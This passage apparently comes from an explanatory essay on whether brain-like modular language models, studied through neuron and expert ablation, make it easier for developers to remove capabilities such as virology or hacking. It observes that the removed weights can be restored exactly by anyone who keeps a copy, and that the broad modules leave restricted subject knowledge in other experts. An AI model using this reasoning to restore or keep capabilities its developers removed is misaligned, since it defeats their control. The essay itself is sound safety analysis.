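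Ablation is a better experiment than a lesion because the removed weights can be restored exactly. Han and colleagues could test all 46 sets of neurons on the same intact model, with no healing between tests and no differences between animals. A neuroscientist using lesions would need a new animal for each set and could never return one to its earlier state. Exact restoration also means that a developer can remove a capability permanently only by deleting every copy of the missing weights, since anyone who has kept them can put them back and regain the full capability immediately.

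### Whether brain-like modules make a model easier to restrict

*Procedural Memory Is Not All You Need* (2025) argues that AI agents need separate modules for different cognitive tasks, like those in the brain, and that this "offers clearer control boundaries". Experiments support this for broad kinds of thinking. Removing a Logic expert makes a model much worse at mathematics, and ablating grammar neurons leaves most reasoning intact.

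However, developers usually want to restrict subjects such as virology, not skills such as logic or grammar, and a question about virology needs the same language, memory and reasoning as a harmless question. The recurrent networks have the same problem on a smaller scale, because they use the same cluster to hold back an answer in every task that includes a delay.

*Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners* used GPT-4o to assign the subjects of MMLU to the model's experts for its ablation analysis. GPT-4o assigned virology and computer security to the World expert, along with high-school biology, US history, marketing and professional law. A developer who removed World to block virology would therefore lose the expert meant for most school subjects.

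The formal reasoning domain is too broad in the same way. Han and colleagues found that mathematics and code share many neurons, which fits the earlier result that deleting a coding region from Llama-3.1-8B badly damaged its mathematics. It might be harder to remove only hacking skills from a model that followed the brain's divisions more closely.

Researchers do not agree on what a brain-like design would be. *The Generalist Brain Module* (2025) contrasts theories in which the whole brain consists of specialised modules with theories in which it has none. It also describes networks that repeat the same general-purpose module many times. Such a network would be modular, but none of its modules would be specific to virology.

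Training can divide a network into more useful modules. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that their method could also create experts for technical fields or natural languages. A virology expert would resemble a GRAM module more than a brain region, but it would be less isolated than a GRAM module because the third stage of training lets every expert learn from whatever text the router sends it. The researchers observed stable routing, which shows which expert processes a text, but the other three could still have learned enough virology to answer after that expert is removed.
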